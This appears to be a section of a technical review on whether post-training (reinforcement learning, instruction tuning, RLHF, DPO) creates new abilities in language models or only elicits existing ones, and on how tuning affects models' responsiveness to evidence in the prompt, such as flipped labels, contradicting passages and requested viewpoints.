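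They also tried to remove an ability from models that write simple children's stories. They took models pretrained on stories that included plot twists, tuned them not to write any, then trained them to write twists again. At the start of this retraining, one tuned model and a control that had never seen twists both included them in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the tuned model included twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on only about 16 stories, but other tuned models also relearned faster than the control.

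A wrapper could explain why a base model responds to vectors from its tuned version, since both would do the task with the same machinery. But Jain and colleagues didn't study instruction following, and the wrappers they could locate were often in the second half of the network, while function vectors take effect in the earlier and middle layers. They also tuned at learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, so each update changed the weights only a little. At the higher of these rates, and with training strings on which the shortcut sometimes failed, even a model that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining learned to do it.

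## Whether reinforcement learning reaches answers the base model cannot

If post-training only makes existing abilities easier to use, a base model should reach the same answers given enough attempts. Researchers have tested this mainly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check thousands of attempts at each problem.

The result depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually produce any proof, since no text has zero probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce within a practical budget. Training counts as elicitation if it only changes how likely those behaviours are, and as creation if it changes which behaviours the model can produce within that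 budget.

An answer that turns up once in a few hundred attempts is within the support, so making it common is elicitation. Li and Liu contrast this with answers behind a "barrier", which need a long chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Training that gets a model past a barrier counts as creation. They acknowledge that accessible support has no unique measure, so anyone who claims creation has to specify a budget.

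### What pass@k measures

The usual budget is a number of attempts, $k$. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its first-try success rate on that problem to 60%, reweighting the answers it could already produce could explain the whole gain.

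A model's average first-try score on a set of problems doesn't determine how many of them it can solve with more tries. A model that averages 1% on 100 problems has an average pass@256 of 92% if it has a 1% chance on each problem, but only 1% if it always solves one problem and never solves the others.

To reduce noise, researchers usually draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random $k$ of them would include a correct one:

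$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 3 correct answers among 1,024, for example, the estimate of pass@128 is 33%.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they chose models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Coding and visual problems showed the same pattern, although the starting models for those already had instruction tuning.

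They also followed a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model while it trained on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, other problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

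The last 300 steps added 16 points to the first-try score on the training problems but only 3 on problems outside the training set, so the model was probably memorising by then. Most of the loss in pass@256 on the other problems also came in those steps. The loss isn't inevitable, since three of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried left pass@256 on those problems very slightly above the base model's.

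The lists of solved problems are better evidence than the averages. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. Only one of the 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved.

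Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contained all of the trained model's reasoning paths. They based this partly on perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. But they made this comparison on only two problems, and perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution. If one crucial token has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%. A solution can therefore have a typical perplexity and still contain a step that the base model would almost never take.

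By contrast, a Qwen model trained with supervision on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts the two were given. This supports Li and Liu's argument that the source of the training responses matters more than whether the method is supervised or reinforcement learning.

### Lucky guesses

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a base model may get credit for guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random from that range would have about a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

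Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had an 8-billion-weight model judge each solution's reasoning several times. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier problem sets, the base model soon solved the problems with correct reasoning, and on Minerva the training brought no improvement.

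Wen and colleagues also proved that a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$ (here not the strength of the KL penalty). If a share $p_c$ of the attempts reason correctly, their average advantage in a large group is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

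where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But if no attempt reasons correctly, there is nothing to reinforce. The theorem therefore describes elicitation, and only the measured gap at 1,024 attempts is evidence of creation.

That gap depends on how the reasoning is judged. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, which may count against a base model that skips steps. Yue and colleagues had earlier checked some solutions by hand and found fewer lucky guesses. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one.

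Even a person may find it hard to say what counts as a valid solution. Yue and colleagues print, as a correct response from the base model, a solution to an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items. The model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The model clearly used the right method, but a strict judge would reject the solution.

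### Longer training

Another reply is that most of these training runs were too short for the model to discover anything. The main example of longer training is ProRL, a recipe Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025. They reported gains on puzzles that the starting model handled badly.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, compared the second version of the ProRL model with its starting model, giving both up to 16,384 attempts at some problems. The ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved 2,388.

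Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly once in $n$ attempts on average, a test with $n$ attempts will include a correct answer only about 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model would differ on some questions. Chance could explain some of the 48 gains, but chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so it can't explain a ratio of 3.6 losses to each gain.

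On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the model given ProRL's longer training solved 96% of questions on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model solved 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. Most of the improvement therefore came from eliciting abilities the starting model already had, with a few likely exceptions.

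ProRL started from a small model already tuned on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. Comparing that model with the final one shows what reinforcement learning added to a reasoning model, but little about how far the final model had moved from pretraining.

### Problems the starting model never solves

Problems that the starting model always fails are the clearest candidates for cases where training creates an ability. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

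Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but almost no program passed every test. When they switched back to pass-or-fail, the success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps or so and then jumped. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

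By Li and Liu's definition, this is creation at a budget of 128 attempts. Training used far more attempts, about 346,000 over 450 steps of 768 each. A success rate too low to show up in the test could still have produced some correct solutions for the later training to reinforce. But the run with only pass-or-fail rewards stalled, so partial credit did lead the model to solutions it wasn't finding without it.

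Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit. Models that first trained on matching other colour patterns later mastered the target family, while models that first trained on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not. On a harder family, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

The puzzle language was new, but scanning a sequence for a pattern is common in computer science texts. Qwen3's pretraining data are not public, and this model had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show how much of the method its earlier training covered.

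### Experiments that control pretraining

To know what a model was trained on, researchers have to pretrain it themselves. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic stories, for example about the number of animals in a zoo. Each problem took 2 to 10 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

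On new problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the first-try score but never pass@128, which was already near its maximum. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern.

On longer problems, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the training problems. The base model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. Training on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both ranges, by as much as 42 points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't have this effect.

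Reweighting, which makes steps a model can already take more likely, can produce full solutions that were practically out of reach before training. Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time and a problem has 20 steps. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that steps succeed independently, which real steps don't. The model solves the problem in about 0.004% of attempts, and even 128 attempts succeed only about 0.5% of the time. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 12% of the time and 128 attempts almost always do. Much of the disagreement about whether training creates abilities may therefore come from whether people look at individual steps or whole solutions.

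Zhang and colleagues then varied the pretraining data. They pretrained each model on problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in another, then used reinforcement learning on problems of every length in both. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve long problems there. At 1%, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

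Reinforcement learning built long solutions in a setting where pretraining had shown only the simplest ones, but it couldn't start from almost nothing. The start it needed was one per cent of 10 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is over 100 times as many as in LIMA's whole training set.

Midtraining could produce some of the same gains. With the same total compute, next-token training on problems of 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the longest problems. A mostly midtrained model did best on problems of 11 to 14 operations, while the longest problems needed more reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn the same material at either stage, so a gain that appears after reinforcement learning in one model may appear before it in another.

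The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, when its training problems are slightly too hard for it. Because these models are tiny and were trained only on arithmetic stories, the experiment can't show how often this happens in a model trained on much of the web.

#### Selecting a strategy

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled instruction tuning instead of pretraining. They taught a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model a form of arithmetic in which symbols replace the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrap around at 11. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits undoing the operations from the end.

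They tuned models on one strategy or on both, using problems of 2 to 5 steps, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of 6 to 9 steps. First-try accuracy on the longer problems was as follows.

| Strategy taught | Find the result: before | Find the result: after | Find the start: before | Find the start: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwards only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
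| Backwards only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both, at random | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The models that knew both strategies quickly learned which one to use for each kind of problem. The model that knew only the backward strategy became much better at it, but never learned to work forwards. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the single-strategy models on problems of 2 to 5 steps, the models didn't improve on longer ones. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result about practice on easy problems.

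They conclude that reinforcement learning selects and improves existing strategies but doesn't invent new ones. However, working forwards through a sum was very unlikely to be new to a pretrained Qwen model. Tuning had trained it on 2,048 backward solutions for up to 20 passes, and presumably made forward ones very rare. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning may fail to recover even an old ability once the model has stopped sampling it.

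### Combining known skills

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can combine skills that a model has only practised separately. They used problems in several parts, where each part depends on the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on problems with three to five parts if instruction tuning had included two-part problems, but no gain if it had included only the separate skills.

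They note that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, in which models did learn to combine functions they already knew. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) also describes the models in that study as having learned combinations that earlier training hadn't taught them.

Experiments on other tasks also gave mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills in isolation. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed when one problem needed both. Sun and colleagues had more success training models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After separate training on moving containers and on gravity, for instance, a model could often write a program that handled both. Success on such combinations rose from near zero to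 60–70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can join two modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect its parts. In both studies, success stayed near zero on problems that needed an entirely different kind of solution.

The evidence is more consistent when training includes some combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. On three-problem chains, a 4-billion-weight model reached 69% accuracy after training on two-problem chains, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they measure how reliably a model solves problems more than whether it can solve them at all. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning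 Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

How well a model learns to combine skills also depends on the form of the combination, which a single pass@k score would not show. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. What models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to larger sets of numbers and to forms of solution that had not come up in training. They learned calculations that split into two balanced halves before they learned long lopsided ones, and some lopsided forms remained unreliable.

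*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models on questions about invented worlds that required linking several facts. A 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model then improved by 56% to 131%, in relative terms, on real questions of this type. The invented facts can't have been in the pretraining data, so the model must have improved at linking facts, not just recalling them. It may still have learned the basics of linking from ordinary text.

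Together, the experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model more complex combinations of skills once it already produces some simple ones. If the model has only learned the skills separately, success probably depends on how often it combines them by chance, which would explain why the results differ between tasks.

### What carries over to RLHF

All these experiments reward correct answers, while RLHF rewards responses that people approve of. The argument about sampling is the one that applies most directly to RLHF, because in both methods a model learns from its own responses and so can't learn from one it never produces.

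Li and Liu's account also covers rewards based on preferences. Under the RLHF formula with $\beta = 0.1$, a response that starts out 1,000 times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two if labellers prefer it 67% of the time. Users may take this change for a new ability.

Applying Wen and colleagues' theorem to human approval takes more care, because the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. For it to carry over, correct reasoning would have to get more approval than flawed reasoning. That may hold when labellers can check the work, but otherwise a confident wrong argument may score just as well, and training would then not favour the correct one.

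RLHF might reach further than training with a pass-or-fail check, because a reward model scores every response. Even when all the responses in a group are poor, training still favours the least bad one, much as it did with partial credit in the factory puzzles. But it favours what people approve of, which matches progress on the problem only if the labellers can recognise that progress.

DPO differs again because its training pairs can come from other models, as Olmo 3's did, so the model isn't limited to what it would have sampled. In this respect, DPO is closer to the tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Pass@k is hard to apply to tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, because nobody has a reliable test of whether any one of 256 samples is correct.

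### New mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, with no human input (Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026). The algorithm is faster than should be possible under a widely held hypothesis.

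Trained systems can therefore produce new mathematics, but reinforcement learning may still mainly make familiar steps more reliable. The results also don't show which stage of training supplied the ability. Pretraining could have provided the mathematical knowledge and most of the techniques, midtraining the practice in long arguments, and reinforcement learning the reliability to finish one. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the same problem to the base model and to versions from each later stage, with the same number of attempts and computing time. Proof checkers would make the grading easy, but a base model that failed in a million attempts might still succeed if given a billion.

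## Whether tuned models can still be moved by evidence in the prompt

Post-training strengthens a model's expectations about what people want. If those expectations work like Bayesian priors, enough evidence in the prompt should still outweigh them. Researchers have tested this with prompts that contradict what a model would otherwise assume about the meaning of a label, a person's tastes, a fact, or which side of a question is right.

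### Flipped and arbitrary labels

The best-known early test used flipped labels, such as "negative" for a favourable film review. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), a group at Google gave models 16 demonstrations per label and averaged accuracy over six tasks with two possible answers each. They graded against the true labels, so a model that ignores the demonstrations stays accurate, one that guesses scores 50%, and one that follows the flipped labels scores well below 50%.

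When all the labels in the prompt were reversed, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed them, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell no lower than about chance. The researchers concluded that only large models can override a semantic prior, which is what pretraining has led a model to expect a word to mean.

Google's PaLM also followed the flipped labels to some extent, with accuracy as low as 31%. The accuracy of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, stayed at or above chance at every size. In the worked example with invented numbers, seven flipped demonstrations outweighed a prior of one in a million, but 32 were not enough for Flan-PaLM. Either its prior for the flipped task was far below one in a million, or each demonstration counted for much less than in the example.

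When the researchers replaced the labels in the demonstrations with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, gained the most. It improved by 9.6 points and nearly matched the untuned model with 62 billion weights. So tuning made the model better at learning a label's meaning from examples, but it increased the model's reliance on meanings it already knew even more.

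One likely reason is that Flan-PaLM's tuning data used labels with their ordinary meanings, so following the demonstrations led to the same answer as following the words. Other tuning may have a different effect. Text-davinci-002, a tuned model from the InstructGPT family, followed flipped labels more closely than PaLM did. The researchers didn't compare it with GPT-3, because they couldn't tell whether the two had the same base model. But its score does show that a model can still override the meaning of a label after instruction tuning.

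### Training on meaningless labels

If training on ordinary labels had taught Flan-PaLM to rely on their meanings, training on meaningless labels might undo some of that. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* by tuning Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters, so the model could work out each task only from the examples. None of this training used flipped labels.

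Symbol tuning raised accuracy on flipped labels by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 for the one with 62 billion and 34.0 for the one with 540 billion. This time the researchers flipped the graded answers too, so a higher score means that the model followed the demonstrations. After this tuning, the models did about as well as the original PaLM models or better. On average they still weren't significantly better than chance, although they clearly followed the flipped labels on some datasets.

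The training also helped on tasks without labels. When the models had to infer a rule for changing a list of numbers, such as removing the last one, accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. But on tasks with ordinary labels, the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points, perhaps because it had overfitted to the symbols, while the larger models improved slightly.

### Small open models

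*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports flipped-label tests on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped labels from a few examples. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero.

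The accuracies are more informative. This table compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contained eight examples.

| Task | Base, true labels | Base, flipped | Tuned, true labels | Tuned, flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9% | 37.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.2% | 41.1% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| Hate speech | 75.2% | 34.6% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
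| News topics (four labels) | 87.9% | 38.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Paraphrase (QQP) | 77.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 71.1% | 54.4% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 71.3% | 57.4% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 70.4% | 54.8% | 74.8% | 53.9% |

With flipped labels, the base model scored lower than the tuned one on six of the eight tasks, which agrees with the PaLM results. The difference is less clear when measured by the drop in score, which was larger for the base model on only five tasks. On film reviews and hate speech, the base model gave the flipped answer more often than the true one, so even a small model can partly override a label's meaning. More examples might have made it follow the flipped labels more often, since its accuracy on SST-2 was 66.4% with four flipped examples and 37.4% with eight.

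Krishna Kumar's prompts also told the model to classify each review as positive or negative, so the examples contradicted the description. A tuned model that follows the description isn't obviously making a mistake, because someone may have mislabelled the examples.

### Examples that elicit and examples that override

Flipped labels are artificial, but people often need a model to depart from its usual expectations. Someone who wants an email in their own style, for example, has to show the model that style. The examples contain information that the model couldn't have had, and it must change its predictions to fit. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this in-context steerability and distinguishes it from using examples to elicit an ability, as when one pair of sentences got GPT-3 to translate from Romanian.

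To measure it, they assembled more than 90 tasks. Many consist of one person's survey answers, film ratings or judgements of whether comments are hateful, and others of random draws from an unknown distribution. The model reads a description and some earlier answers, then predicts the next one. They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave each tuned model the best of three prompt formats.

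Accuracy was significantly worse after tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in only 7. Two of the 7 involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to the purpose of the models' post-training. On eight ordinary ability tests, also with examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. So the tuned models could still use examples when the task had one correct answer that didn't depend on whose answers they were predicting.

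Some of the differences in accuracy are small. On questions from the World Values Survey, with up to 21 of a person's earlier answers in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy was 42.1% before tuning and 40.4% after. Its average loss rose much more, from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model assigned very little probability to answers other than its best guess.

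These scores also average over prompts with few and many examples, so they reflect both how good a model's early guesses are and how much it learns from each further example. A tuned model that started with worse guesses would score lower even if it learned just as quickly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create priors too strong for examples to override, or may focus too much on tasks with a single right answer, but they did not test these explanations separately.

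The researchers' training method, Spectrum Tuning, normally starts from the base model. A training text usually contains a description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order, and only the outputs count towards the loss. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best if it spreads its probability over all the outputs that fit. It can predict later outputs better by learning from the earlier ones. The researchers leave the description out of about a fifth of the texts.

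On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched the base model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, did better in 3 and worse in 2. The method thus mostly preserves steerability that ordinary tuning would have weakened. But it doesn't produce a good assistant. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise constraints, Gemma scored 41% after Spectrum Tuning, while Google's own tuned version scored 81%.

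Sorensen and colleagues also applied the method to models that had already had ordinary instruction tuning. Before this, those models' average loss on the multiple-choice tasks was 2.6 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. Afterwards it was 8% higher, and accuracy was slightly better. Training on about 39,000 texts therefore reversed most of the damage.

### Passages that contradict memorised facts

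A user may also supply facts that differ from what the model memorised in pretraining. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested models with questions about passages that contained invented world events or altered biographies of real people. It also asked them to give famous sayings unusual endings, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

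They repeated these tests throughout instruction tuning. For Llama 2 7B, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving. Pythia and Mistral models showed the same rise and fall. The peak often came well before the model had gone through the tuning data once. By these figures, longer tuning undid most of Llama 2's early gain but left it slightly above the base model.

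Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the model's reduced reliance on the prompt. In a test about capitals, reliance still fell after they removed every tuning example that mentioned a country or its capital, so the model wasn't just falling back on memorised tuning facts that contradicted the test passages. Reliance also fell when they tuned the model on only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that included a passage, which rules out a shortage of such examples as the cause.

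Removing the quarter of those examples that the model could predict best without the passage nearly stopped this. A model may not need to read an overview of Lionel Messi's career to say which country he plays for, but it does need to read a table of scores to rank the players in it.

Their analysis of a one-layer transformer explains why the fall comes late. In next-token training, each example raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. As an invented example, suppose $p$ starts at 0.1 when the answer is only in the passage and at 0.6 when the model has also memorized it. The increases are then proportional to 0.9 and 0.4, so training mainly teaches the model to use the passage. Later, $p$ might be 0.99 for the first kind of example and 0.9 for the second, which makes the increases proportional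 to 0.01 and 0.1. The examples with memorized answers now dominate, and training shifts the model's attention back towards what it has memorized.

This suggests that the choice of tuning data matters more than instruction tuning itself, and other studies support that. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with supplied information relied more on that information and less on memory. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), a model tuned on examples that required strict use of supplied claims stayed close to those claims, and preference training strengthened the effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that instructions that depend on supplied context were rare in all three of the ordinary tuning datasets it examined.

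More reliance on the prompt isn't always better. If a search tool returns a document that names Lyon as the capital of France, most users would want the model to ignore it. Goyal and colleagues tested whether a model can follow a passage, but a useful assistant also has to judge when to follow one.

### Taking the other side on request

Comparisons of released models can't show how steerability changes during training, but Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tracked it while tuning models in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six contrasts in cultural values, such as individual choice against obligations to a group. For each contrast, they tuned one copy of a model towards each side, then tested both copies on new questions.

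At each stage, they measured the model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the side the model chooses when the prompt doesn't specify one. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows both an instruction to answer from one side and the opposite instruction. Recognition is the share on which it correctly identifies which answer expresses each side. The results for Llama 3.1 were as follows.

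| Stage | Default on trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After supervised tuning towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The first default is 50% because the researchers averaged the results of training towards each side. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 updates. By the end of the one-sided training, the model chose the trained side on almost every question, even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other. The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

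This training is much more one-sided than ordinary post-training, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as a model of how developers train assistants. Also, one of their three starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, wasn't a base model in the usual sense, because it was already a finished assistant.

A model's default can change without much loss of steerability. Training GPT-4.1 mini with DPO moved the default almost entirely to the trained side at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest tie to the starting model ($\beta = 2$) and fell below 25% with the weakest ($\beta = 0.05$).

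RLHF moved Llama 3.1's default further when the KL penalty was weaker. The model chose the trained side on 52% of questions at $\beta = 0.2$ and on 90% at $\beta = 0.02$. (The $\beta$ values here are the reciprocals of those the researchers report, because they define $\beta$ inversely.) At the weakest penalty they tried, $\beta = 0.001$, the model chose the trained side on 92% of questions when all the preference labels favoured that side, 93% when three quarters did and 70% when 55% did. When three quarters of the labels favoured one side, the reward model scored the majority's answer higher on almost every question. RLHF then amplified this preference, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

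A weaker penalty is less consistently linked to lower steerability. The link appeared on multiple-choice questions, but many of these models put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters, so that measurement is not very reliable. When the RLHF models answered in their own words, those with the weakest penalties ended up more steerable than most of the others. Steerability in these answers declined mainly with longer training.

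To limit the effect on defaults, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to RLHF. The developer chooses a target $q(s)$ for how often each perspective $s$ should appear, and the best possible result is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the new penalty. If RLHF alone would express one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 91% and $\alpha = 1$ gives the even split. Among responses that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as RLHF would set them. In two small trials, a practical version moved the defaults closer to the target, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether it preserves steerability.

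### Erased abilities and hidden ones

When a model fails to take the other side, it may have lost the ability to identify that side's answer, or it may identify the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. They count most of the failures as "can't" because the models mostly failed to recognize the other side's answer on the same questions where steering failed.

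A third possibility is that one-sided training made the trained answer so automatic that the question hardly affects it. A model that always picks the same answer also fails the recognition test, which requires matching an answer to each side, but it may still know enough to tell the sides apart.

Some of the results fit this explanation better. Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%. It must therefore have followed both instructions on at least half of the questions where it failed that test, so a model doesn't always need whatever the test measures to take a side on request. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, training towards one group's views raised recognition from 13% to 33% but lowered steerability from 46% to 31%.

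The recovery in the table suggests that the ability was hidden rather than erased. The extra training included no instructions to take a side, and the researchers tested steerability on different questions. In 10 of the 12 runs, the model also kept its trained default on at least 92% of questions. If one-sided training had erased the model's knowledge of the opposing view, we would expect a few hundred questions about recognition to restore much less of the ability.

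But the extra training may also have taught the model something new. Recognition started at 76% and ended at 94%, and on the political survey it started at 13% and ended at 64%. Dierking and colleagues also caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may help directly with the other. A control model that had never been able to take both sides, like the control in Jain and colleagues' plot-twist experiment, would show how much the training can teach from scratch.

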